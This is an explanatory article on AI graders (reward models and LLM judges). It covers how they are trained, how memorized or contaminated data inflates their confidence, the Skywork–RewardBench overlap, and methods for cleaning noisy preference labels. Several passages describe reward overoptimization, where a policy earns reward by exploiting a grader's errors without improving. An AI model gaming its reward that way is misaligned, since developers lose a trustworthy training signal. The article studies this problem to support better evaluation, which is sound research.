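# AI Graders That Judge Data They Were Trained On

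## How AI graders are trained and how they come to grade familiar material

Developers of large language models (LLMs) now use other AI models to judge much of what their models write. A grader is any model whose scores, labels or choices are used as feedback or evaluation. It may pick the better of two draft answers, rate a summary from 1 to 10, or mark a test that would take a team of people weeks. AI graders appeal to developers largely because they cost less than people. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the price of a single preference judgment at a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI model.

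AI graders are trained on very large amounts of text, and some of what they grade is already familiar to them. A grader may have trained on the example it is scoring, written the answer itself, or produced text used to train the model that wrote the answer. Any such earlier contact is called exposure, and it can change a grade even when the quality of the work is the same.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

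AI graders are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected such pairs at the AI company Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers typed a message in a chat window, read two replies, and chose the more helpful and honest one before continuing the conversation. For a separate set on harmful requests, workers chose the more harmful reply. The researchers discarded comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest degree of preference and counted the rest equally, regardless of how strong the preference was.

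To turn such choices into scores, most teams use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden positive strength p, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the form in common use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

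The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

A reward model is a language model fitted to preference pairs so that it gives any response a numerical score. Its builders typically attach a small extra layer that converts the network's final internal state into one number. Training then adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing this quantity for each pair:

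loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses tie, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 0.002 when it leads by 6. The loss never reaches zero, and a wider gap still lowers it a little even when the model already ranks the pair well. This matters when training uses the same pair repeatedly.

The last stage trains the policy, the model that the developers want to improve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the reward model is now frozen. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.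 The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Replacing the human labeler

The label in this pipeline doesn't have to come from a person. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model picks the better response, and the later steps can stay the same. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI. In that work, according to Lambert, a model compares two responses using a principle drawn from a written list.

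In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) use a version of Google's PaLM 2 to label preferences. They give the model instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a text with two candidate responses, and ask it which is preferable. They take the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. Because the order of the candidates can affect the result, they run each pair in both orders and average the results. This produces a soft label, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the other, and a reward model trains on these labels much as it would on human ones. The paper also describes a shortcut that skips the reward model. During reinforcement learning, an LLM rates each of the policy's responses from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the LLM gives to each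 and rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

That shortcut uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted, and sometimes fine-tuned, to grade or compare responses. A Bradley-Terry reward model outputs only a number and must first be trained on preference pairs. An LLM judge instead writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning, and takes its criteria from the prompt, so a team can change them by editing the prompt. The two categories now overlap. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats LLM judges as the most common kind of "generative" reward model, which outputs text from which software extracts a score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a shift from judges that relied on prompting alone to judges trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

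Record-keeping matters most for working out which data a grader was trained on. A team that trains a reward model has a list of the pairs it used, but it will rarely know everything in the pretraining data of a judge it rents from another company. This problem partly applies to reward models too, since they also start from a pretrained language model.

### Held-out data, memorization and calibration

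A model's training set is the set of examples it learns from. Developers keep back other examples, called a held-out set, to estimate how the model will do on new material. A grade is in-sample if the graded example was in the grader's training set, and out-of-sample if it was not. Bai and colleagues normally held out 5% of their comparisons, and 35% when they wanted better statistics on calibration.

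A reward model may have trained on the responses in a held-out pair even if it never trained on the pair itself. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that Lambert describes, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. If a team shuffles those pairs and holds some out at random, the held-out pairs will mostly contain responses the reward model has already trained on. Splitting the data by prompt avoids this problem.

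A model memorizes when it stores something specific to a training example instead of a pattern that carries over to others. Suppose people would split evenly on a pair of responses, but the one worker who labeled it chose A. The correct score difference is zero. A large enough reward model can still lower its loss by tying a high score to some peculiarity of A's wording, and the loss keeps falling as that score rises. Each extra pass over the data gives the model another chance to do this. Most developers therefore train reward models for a single pass, according to Lambert.

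Calibration is the match between a grader's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated reward model gives 73% to each of a hundred pairs, people should agree with it on about 73 of them. A grader can be calibrated without being accurate. If it answered 50% every time, with the responses in random order, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Memorization harms calibration in a way that is hard to detect using the training data. In the example above, the reward model becomes nearly certain that people prefer A, and a check against the training set finds nothing wrong because the label there agrees. Only new human judgments of the same pair would expose the error.

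### Four kinds of exposure

The most direct exposure is training on both the item and its label. Suppose a reward model trains on two summaries of a news story, with a label that favors the shorter one, and a month later an engineer runs the model over the whole dataset to look for labeling mistakes. Its score for that pair partly reflects the label the engineer is checking. The same problem arises whenever a team uses a grader to audit, filter or relabel the data it was trained on. Cross-fitting addresses this by labeling each example with a grader that never trained on it. Exposure through public datasets is harder to notice. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released their helpfulness comparisons together with the workers' choices, and Lee and colleagues later used PaLM 2 to relabel Anthropic's comparisons. Any labeler whose pretraining text includes such a release has trained on the human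 choices as well as the pairs.

A grader can also have the item or the prompt in its training data without the label. For example, its pretraining text might include a physics question from a web forum with ungraded replies, and it might later grade a new model's answer to that question. Something similar happens routinely in reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues trained their policy on 137,000 prompts from the comparisons that had trained the reward model, plus 369,000 that a language model wrote to imitate human queries. The policy's responses were new, so they had no labels. But the reward model had already trained on two labeled responses to each of the 137,000 older prompts, so this case is close to one where the grader has seen the label. If the policy resembles the model that wrote those responses, it may write something very similar to one of them, and the old label then influences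 the new grade. Lee and colleagues also took the prompts for their dialogue policies from the training portions of the preference datasets.

The same issue in test sets is called contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test items, their answers or their labels. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the research institute Ai2, reports a typical defense. The developers split each test item into overlapping eight-token sequences and removed material from the later stages of training if it matched at least half of an item's sequences. This filtering affects only the training data of the model being tested, not that of any judge that later grades its answers.

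A grader can also be familiar with a text because it wrote it. For example, a judge may compare two cover letters, one of which it wrote an hour earlier, without having trained on either. Several recent training methods deliberately have a model grade its own output. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about sound recordings, the critic is a copy of the policy's own weights, and it compares each new chain of reasoning with a reference chain. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent produces two solutions that both pass all the tests, and the same model then decides which shows better working habits. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same model as the grader and as the starting point for the policy. The grader stayed fixed while the policy changed, so it was strictly the author only at the outset.

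In the fourth kind, the grader supplied training data to the model that wrote the item. Suppose a large model writes ten thousand sample answers and a small model trains on them. The large model then grades new answers from the small model against answers from a model trained on human writing. The large model didn't write any of the answers it is grading, but the small model learned from its writing. Developers call this kind of training distillation, and it is now common. Many of the worked solutions in the training data of *Olmo 3* came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the team built its preference pairs by matching responses from Qwen3 32B with deliberately worse ones. Anyone who uses one of those three models to grade Olmo 3 risks preference leakage, a grader's bias toward models trained on data from itself or a related model.

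One project can involve several of these at once. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-sounding a model's answers are in 47 languages, trains a judge from the small model Qwen3-4B, then uses it to reward a policy that also starts from Qwen3-4B. The policy trains on 3,000 prompts from the project's own dataset, also called MENLO, and some of these prompts may be familiar to the judge.

### Why a wrong grade costs more in training

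Suppose a policy writes eight equally good responses to a prompt, and the grader scores seven of them at 0 and one, by mistake, at 2. If the scores are used only to rank the policy against other models, the mistake raises its average score by 0.25 on one prompt out of perhaps a thousand. Errors elsewhere may cancel it, and anyone who doubts the ranking can grade the responses again.

Reinforcement learning uses the same numbers differently. Common algorithms subtract the group's average score from each response's score, so the seven responses count as −0.25 and the overrated one as +1.75. The update then makes the policy more likely to write like the overrated response. Since all eight were equally good, the learning signal for that prompt is entirely error. Adding 2 to every score would have done no harm, because subtracting the average removes uniform inflation. Exposure is a problem because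 it may inflate one response's score and not another's in the same group.

Training can also steer the policy toward a grader's mistakes. Bai and colleagues point out that the algorithm raises the score in any way it can, so wherever the reward model departs from human judgment, the policy can gain reward without getting better. Accuracy on a fixed list of pairs is therefore an incomplete guide to how a grader will perform in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) separately tests graders on fixed comparisons and the policies trained with their rewards.

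The mistake then remains in the policy's weights, where it can affect answers to other prompts, and correcting the original grade will not remove it. The next grader may also learn it. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models about once a week on comparisons that included the latest policies' responses. Crowdworkers labeled those responses, so they had a chance to catch the previous reward model's mistakes. Under RLAIF, the grader that made the mistake may also produce the next label.

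## Overconfidence on examples the grader was trained on

A reward model can be well calibrated on new pairs and still be too confident about the pairs it trained on. The extra confidence comes from fitting those pairs, and statisticians can calculate its effect on some measures of error exactly.

### Why fitted graders repeat their labels

Consider a grader that learns to rate essays from n examples, each with a single human rating. Each rating y_i is partly chance, since another rater might have chosen a slightly different number. After training, the grader predicts ŷ_i for essay i. Its in-sample error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the ratings it trained on. To measure its out-of-sample error, have new people rate the same essays and compare the predictions with their ratings. The expected gap is:

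out-of-sample error − in-sample error = (2/n) × Σ Cov(ŷ_i, y_i)

Each covariance measures how much a prediction varies with the random part of its own label. The grader partly repeats the labels it trained on, so checking it against those labels overstates its accuracy.

The formula comes from expanding (ŷ − y)² into ŷ² − 2ŷy + y². The squared terms have the same average for old and new ratings, so they cancel, leaving only the cross term. Its average differs because training pulled the prediction toward the old rating but not the new one.

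Suppose there are 100 essays and the ratings scatter around each essay's true average with a variance of 1. A grader that knew every true average would have a mean squared error of 1 on both the training ratings and new ratings of the same essays. For a grader that fits ten adjustable weights by least squares, the expected error is 0.2 higher on new ratings than on training ratings. A grader that memorizes every training rating has an error of 0 on those ratings and 2 on new ones, twice the error of the grader that knew the true averages.

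Reward models minimize log loss instead of squared error, but similar algebra works. Let d be the score difference r_A − r_B, and let y be 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The loss for the pair is log(1 + e^d) − y·d. Only the last term involves the label, so the expected gap is the average of Cov(d_i, y_i). This version matters more for reward models because a score difference has no upper limit, so a single label can move it as far as training allows.

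Both formulas assume new labels for the same items. New prompts usually add error because the grader must also generalize to text it has never processed.

### A comparison that happens only once

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) illustrate the extreme case in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three options. Option 1 has a true score of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true scores of 0, so under the Bradley-Terry model option 1 should beat either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once.

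Fitting works well for options 1 and 2. Option 1 wins about 731 comparisons and loses about 269, and the loss is lowest when the score gap is close to its true value of 1. A wider gap would increase the loss on the comparisons option 1 lost by more than it would reduce it on those option 1 won.

Options 1 and 3 are compared only once, so nothing keeps the fitted gap between their scores finite. If option 1 wins, the loss keeps falling as its lead grows, so the gap goes to plus infinity. If option 3 wins, the gap goes to minus infinity. The fitted model therefore gives the observed winner a 100% chance of winning, when option 1's true chance is 73%. In the 27% of cases where option 3 wins, the model gives 100% to the wrong option, and a policy that maximizes these scores would settle on option 3, which is a small example of overoptimization.

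More data does not necessarily help. If every pair's share of the dataset stays fixed, the fitted scores approach the true ones as the dataset grows. But for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-option problem in which options 1 and 3 are compared about once on average. With at least 9% probability, the fitted model's expected loss on new labels is arbitrarily large.

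Most pairs of responses in preference datasets for language models have only one label, so these datasets are more like the lone comparison than the thousand repeated ones. But a neural network can't set each score freely, because it uses the same weights to score every response. Other examples therefore limit how much one label can change a score. Larger networks and repeated passes over the data weaken that limit.

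Zhu and colleagues also use the example to explain why stopping early works. If all scores start equal and training takes one step on the whole dataset, each option's score moves in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Even if option 1 loses to option 3, its wins exceed its losses by about 461, while option 3's exceed its losses by 1. Option 1 stays well ahead because one step only slightly moves the score of an option with a single comparison.

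### One pass or two

Developers of large reward models encountered this problem early. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, which found that a reward model's loss on test data could rise after one epoch (one full pass through the training data). Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model for businesses, describes reward models that memorized so much that a second epoch on the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance".

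Cohere responded by training in two stages on different data. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality samples, relabeled by a group of reward models, for one epoch. The second used about 350,000 higher-quality samples and a much lower learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Many labels were soft. Even the most trusted preferences had a target of 0.999 instead of 1, and trusted ties had 0.5. These targets remove the incentive to widen the gap between scores indefinitely, because the loss for a target of 0.999 is lowest at a gap of about 6.9.

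Training for two epochs doesn't always produce a poor reward model. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters for two epochs on about 82,000 pairs. The models scored 92.5% and 93.8% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The larger model led the public leaderboard in October 2024. Cohere's reward model later scored 92.7%.

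The source of the labels may explain much of the difference. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled about 73% of the Skywork pairs. It scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected responses. Such labels are less random than one person's choice between two similar answers, so a model has less noise to memorize. The labels still contain ArmoRM's errors, but a model can learn these as a consistent pattern, and they will then affect its scores on new pairs too.

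Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tested how much this dataset's clean labels matter. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the Skywork data scored 83.85% on RewardBench. The score fell to 69.41% with 20% of the training labels flipped at random, and to 60.60% with 40% flipped. This doesn't show how much of the drop came from memorizing individual labels, since flipped labels also make the general pattern harder to learn. Cohere doesn't say which labels its collapsing models had trained on, so this explanation remains untested.

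Skywork also trained more gently, with about 1,300 updates over two epochs, compared with about 3,900 in Cohere's first stage. Its peak learning rate for the smaller model was a twentieth of Cohere's first-stage rate, although Cohere's larger batches account for part of that difference.

RewardBench may also miss the problem because it records only which response scores higher, not by how much. A model could become badly overconfident without its benchmark score falling. Some Skywork training prompts also overlapped with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues later raised the larger model's score to 96.8% through more filtering, and said it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting or better reward signals. Their published results include no one-epoch version for comparison, so they show that a second epoch need not ruin a reward model, but not whether it helps.

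In other kinds of training, a model can perform better even as its test loss rises. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that learned to reason by imitating worked solutions. Repeating a small dataset for many epochs raised their loss on held-out data, yet they performed better than models trained once on more data. This finding transfers poorly to reward models, because people use only the final answer from a reasoning model, while reinforcement learning uses the size of every score from a reward model. Excess confidence in those scores therefore directly affects the policy's training.

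### The same pair, seen and unseen

Comparing one epoch with two shows only the overall effect of memorization. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured it for individual pairs. They trained 25 copies of a reward model on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair was used to train 20 copies and withheld from the other five. They define a pair's counterfactual memorization as the average probability that the 20 copies gave to the human's choice, minus the average that the other five gave.

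The team ran the experiment on two public datasets of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. They kept each person's pairs together when splitting the data, so the model was never tested on someone whose other choices it had trained on. They trained for three epochs, longer than necessary, to bring out memorization. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the model returned to familiar pairs. Between the end of the first epoch and the end of the third, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

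Models gave most pairs a higher probability if they had trained on them. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the size of the human preference was among the strongest predictors of memorization, although one might expect models to memorize the hard cases, where no general rule gives the right answer. When people strongly preferred one response, models became very confident after training on the pair but often didn't predict the strong preference if the pair was new. The researchers attribute this to the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as a model widens the gap between two responses it already ranks correctly. On PRISM, the training loss also included the size of each person's preference, so part of the link between preference size and memorization was built in. But the same pattern appeared on Community Alignment, where people only picked a favorite.

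Memorization can also hide a grader's shortcuts. The reward models had learned that people usually prefer longer answers and answers that comply with the request. When a person had chosen a shorter answer, the models tended to memorize the exception but still favored the longer response on similar pairs they hadn't trained on. Checking for length bias on the training pairs would therefore underestimate it.

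These experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model and trained a number of weights equal to about 2% of the model's total, which usually reduces memorization. A partial repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model showed slightly more memorization and little improvement on unseen pairs. Each estimate for an unseen pair comes from only five training runs, so the figures for individual pairs are noisy.

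Counterfactual memorization measures a shift in confidence, but checking calibration also requires knowing how often the grader is right. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary conversations between people and chatbots, measures calibration on unseen pairs. It converts the score difference for each pair in a benchmark to a confidence with the formula σ(a × difference + b), choosing a and b using half of the pairs and testing the result on the rest. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.76 percentage points.

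This correction would not work the same way on training pairs. If a grader gives a score difference of 3 to both a familiar pair and a new one, the formula assigns them the same confidence, even though the familiar pair's score partly repeats the label the grader was trained on. Fitting a and b to the training pairs would be worse, because the grader's high confidence appears justified on those pairs. Good calibration on new data is therefore weak evidence that a team can trust the same grader to audit its own training set.

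### Memorizing wrong labels

Repeating a label does the most harm when the label is wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, the set of comparisons that Bai and colleagues released. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 20% to 30% for the same dataset. Some disputed labels are probably matters of taste, which makes a wrong preference hard to define and may partly explain why the estimates differ.

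Others look like plain mistakes. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a new cat owner asks what they need. The chosen reply is "What do you want to know?", and the rejected one begins by explaining that the cat needs warmth, food and safety. In another, someone asks how to steal a neighbor's jewelry, and the chosen reply explains how to break in.

*CleanRM* (2026) analyzes mathematically how wrong labels affect a reward model trained with feedback on single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each example has its own probability ρ of carrying the wrong label. In the expected training loss, a share 1 − ρ pulls the model toward the true preference and a share ρ pulls it toward the opposite. When ρ is high, the wrong label dominates and training pushes the model to memorize it. In practice, most examples get only one label, so among examples with ρ at 30%, three in ten pull the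 model entirely the wrong way, even though the average pull is in the right direction.

Examples with wrong labels often show a different pattern of loss during training. Zhang and colleagues recorded the loss of each HH-RLHF pair across several epochs. Most pairs settled at a low loss. Pairs with doubtful labels tended to keep a high loss, and pairs that even people found hard to judge had losses that fluctuated sharply. The researchers then trained a reward model on only the half of the data with the lowest average loss. The policy trained with this model won 40.7% of comparisons on helpfulness, lost 21.6%, and tied the rest. A policy trained with a reward model that used all the data won 32.0% and lost 25.0%.

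Reward models can learn something useful from very noisy data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for five epochs after replacing half its labels with random ones. It still scored 75.7% and 62.9% on two benchmarks, compared with 53.2% and 45.2% when every label was random. But replacing labels at random is milder than flipping them, because a random label is sometimes right.

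Some models also memorize errors faster than others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this in policies, not graders, by replacing some of the correct answers used in reinforcement learning with common wrong ones. Llama models fitted the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones. Qwen models kept improving on math and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. If graders differ in the same way, a number of epochs that is safe for one reward model may be too many for another.

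### Letting a model correct its own labels

Zhu and colleagues' remedy for the three-option problem, iterative data smoothing, uses the reward model to soften its own training labels. After each epoch, every label moves part of the way toward the model's prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability

The language-model experiments used a β of 0.7. Suppose a wrong label says that A won, but after one epoch the model gives A only a 40% chance of winning. The label drops from 1 to 0.58. If the prediction stays at 40%, the next update lowers the label to about 0.45, and training on the pair no longer pushes the model to prefer A. The method relies on scores and labels changing at different speeds. For options that often appear together, the scores reach sensible values before the labels change much. For a rare pair, the label drifts toward 0.5 before the scores have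 moved far, so the model scores the two options nearly equally.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model relabeled the pairs and served as the ground truth. Under ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, but with smoothing it kept falling until training converged. A policy trained with the ordinary reward model began to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while a policy trained with the smoothed one kept improving. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training barely reduced test accuracy, but the resulting policies were clearly worse. This again suggests that accuracy can fail to reflect damage to the scores.

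These models are small by current standards, and the labels came from a reward model that follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, while human labels follow it less closely. The method also has to stop in time. Zhu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the labels and scores stop changing only when every option has the same score. In their experiments, they used a separate validation set to choose the best version of the model after each epoch and returned to that version, so labels the model had not trained on limited how far its self-correction could go.

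Smoothing also does little once the model has memorized a wrong label, because the prediction that should correct the label mostly repeats it. If the model now gives the wrong label A a 98% chance, smoothing lowers A's value only from 1 to 0.986. Distillation has a similar problem when a teacher model labels examples from its own training data.

Training pulls a model's predictions toward its labels, so a prediction that still disagrees with its label is fairly strong evidence that the label is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the label is right, since a model will also agree with a mistake it has memorized. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a model disagreed with, about 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a summarization dataset, then trained policies directly on the original and the corrected preferences. The policies trained on corrected labels beat their starting model 55.7% and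 60.2% of the time, a larger improvement than the original labels gave.

Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model that filtered its own training data with two reward models that filtered each other's. The single model dropped the pairs with the highest loss from each batch. The two models trained side by side, and each chose the low-loss pairs that the other would learn from. They also worked through the data from easy to hard, to keep them at a similar level. Another version used the easy-to-hard ordering with a single model and no filtering. The table gives RewardBench accuracy after training on HH-RLHF.

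| Labels flipped | Standard training | Model filters its own data | Easy pairs first, no filtering | Two models filter for each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.53% | 71.24% | 73.72% | 77.63% |
| 20% | 65.78% | 70.39% | 72.62% | 76.19% |
| 40% | 64.42% | 67.56% | 71.50% | 74.36% |

Self-filtering beat standard training at every noise level, so a model can remove some of the bad labels in its own training data. But self-filtering always did worse than ordering the data and keeping every pair, and its advantage over standard training shrank as the noise grew. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, in which a model keeps the pairs that agree with its current errors and then trains on them again. Having two models did not by itself explain the better results, since averaging two separately trained reward models gave only 68.79%.

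The paired reward models made different mistakes, so one could reject a label that the other had begun to memorize. But both drew their training data from the same dataset over two epochs, so by the second epoch, the model reviewing an example might already have trained on it.

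## Judges that have memorized the question, the answer or the official label

Developers gather pretraining text from the web, where many benchmarks appear with their answers and human labels. Few commercial developers publish what they gathered, so a team that uses one of their models as a judge often can't tell which benchmarks the model was trained on. For example, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tests a model that labels text and whose training data are not public. The researchers could not rule out contamination, so they looked for indirect signs of it.

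### How each kind of memory changes a grade

Memorizing the prompt alone probably matters least. When a judge compares several responses to the same prompt, its familiarity with the prompt is the same for all of them, so no response gains an obvious advantage.

A judge often grades more accurately when it has memorized the reference answer. Suppose a judge can't solve a hard integral but has memorized the published result, π/4. It will correctly mark down a polished solution that ends in π/2. But such grades can mislead a team that uses them to estimate the judge's skill. A judge might grade 95% of published problems correctly but only 75% of new ones, and in reinforcement learning the policy mostly writes answers to new ones. The judge may also accept a solution with faulty steps because it ends in the memorized result. If the published answer is wrong, the judge will reject correct solutions.

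Memory of published human labels inflates agreement with people, the figure that teams most often use to choose a judge. If a judge recalls a share m of the labels, and agrees with people at a rate a on the rest, then:

measured agreement = m + (1 − m) × a

A judge that agrees with people on 70% of new items but has memorized 20% of the published labels would score 76% on the published items. It would outscore a judge that has memorized none and agrees with people 74% of the time, even though the second judge would do better on new items. This calculation assumes that the memorized items are no easier than the others.

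Very high agreement with human labels can be a sign that a judge has memorized them. Suppose that for every pair of responses, 80% of people prefer one and 20% the other. Two randomly chosen people will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always picks the more popular response will match a single person's label 80% of the time, so a judge can exceed the human agreement rate without having memorized anything. But a judge that relies only on the responses can't average more than 80%. If two people agree on a share h of two-way choices, the limit for such a judge is at most (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2. A judge that scores well above that limit probably has information about the particular labels in the dataset.

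A judge that has memorized a wrong label repeats the mistake. If it had memorized the HH-RLHF label favoring the burglary instructions, it would choose them too, and a comparison with the dataset would count its choice as correct. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect even when the judge doesn't remember individual pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human labels inherit the biases and inconsistencies in those labels.

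A second judge may not catch the error either, and if the two judges agree, their agreement alone doesn't show why. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that two models may agree because they reasoned independently, trained on the same contaminated benchmark, or share parts of a training pipeline.

### Leaking test items on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure most directly by creating it, as Verhoeven and colleagues did for reward models. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) reports a similar experiment on models that answer questions. Chai, Yu and Sakuma fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on general instructions plus a small set of leaked benchmark items, each repeated three times. They trained a clean copy on the same number of examples, with no benchmark items. The two benchmarks were TruthfulQA, which tests for common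 misconceptions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| What leaked into training | TruthfulQA, clean | TruthfulQA, leaked | MMLU, clean | MMLU, leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test items | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Paraphrases of test items | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Other items from the same benchmark | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

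A few repetitions were enough for the model to learn nearly all the leaked TruthfulQA answers. But training on other TruthfulQA items, without the test items, helped almost as much, so the model had evidently learned something general about what correct TruthfulQA answers look like. On MMLU, training on other items helped much less, so most of the gain came from the leaked questions themselves.

These figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary pretraining, where a benchmark may appear once among trillions of words. They also measure how models answer questions, not how they grade answers. A researcher could measure the effect on a judge by fine-tuning several copies of one model, leaking only the prompts to one, the reference answers to another and the human labels to a third, and comparing them with a copy that saw none of this data. Reversing some of the leaked labels would help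 separate memory from skill, since a judge that hadn't seen them would have little reason to give the reversed labels.

### RewardBench prompts in the Skywork training data

The best-documented contamination of a grader's benchmark involves the Skywork reward models. While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that thousands of the models' training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Nathan Lambert, who helped create RewardBench, published the code for finding matching prompts on GitHub, as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

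The code splits every prompt into all its n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) from 7 to 13 words long, then counts how many a training prompt shares with a benchmark prompt. One shared n-gram is enough for a match, so a stock phrase of seven words can trigger one. Longer overlaps score much higher, because a shared run of N words contains 7N − 63 n-grams if N is at least 13. Lambert's three example matches are clearly copies. Their scores of 2,128, 350 and 294 fit unbroken runs of 313, 59 and 51 words, not counting one-letter words, which the code ignores. The longest is a proposal for a game of 20 Questions about the user's personality.

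In Skywork's 80K preference dataset, 5,402 training prompts matched 673 RewardBench prompts. The public dataset Preference 700K, which developers had used to train several leading reward models, had 15,349 prompts matching 800 in the benchmark. Nectar, another popular public dataset, had 2,394 matching 381.

The overlap between Skywork's data and RewardBench was accidental. Most of the matching prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a set of prompts written by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Magpie method gives a chat model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model then generates a message. natolambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on the matching RewardBench prompts. Some RewardBench prompts came from Alpaca, a widely used training set, so Llama could have learned those without training on RewardBench.

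Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, which reduced the number of flagged training prompts from 5,402 to 445. The number of affected benchmark prompts fell much less, from 673 to 460, because a benchmark prompt stays on the list if even one matching training prompt remains. They then retrained both reward models on the roughly 77,000 remaining pairs.

| RewardBench category | 8B, original | 8B, cleaned data | 27B, original | 27B, cleaned data |
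|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| **Average** | **92.5** | **93.1** | **93.8** | **94.3** |

Both reasoning scores rose. If the original models had relied on memorized verdicts, the scores should have fallen, especially in reasoning, because 530 of the 673 matched prompts were math or coding problems, which count as reasoning. Removing every remaining match and training again gave almost identical results.

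A judge can train on a benchmark's prompts without memorizing its verdicts, because a verdict depends on the responses as well as the prompt. RewardBench's coding items pair working code with a version that contains a bug. The Magpie Ultra pairs had different responses, which were written by Llama and labeled by another reward model, ArmoRM. Memorizing ArmoRM's choice between two Llama programs would not show which RewardBench program had the bug. The judge might still have learned something useful about the problem, such as what a correct solution usually looks like.

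Exposure could also have lowered the scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with those RewardBench measures. For instance, if ArmoRM had scored a well-presented wrong answer to a familiar math problem higher than the correct one, training on that pair would have made the model more likely to fail the benchmark's version.

However, Liu and colleagues mention early stopping only for the retrained models. Early stopping uses a small validation set to decide when to end training. Gains of half a point could come from ending training at a better time or from ordinary variation between runs. The results are good evidence against a large benefit from the overlap, but they can't rule out a small one that the other changes concealed.

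### Lower scores on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench in which about 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased messages that people had sent to chatbots. The team checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used benchmarks. Models score on average about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

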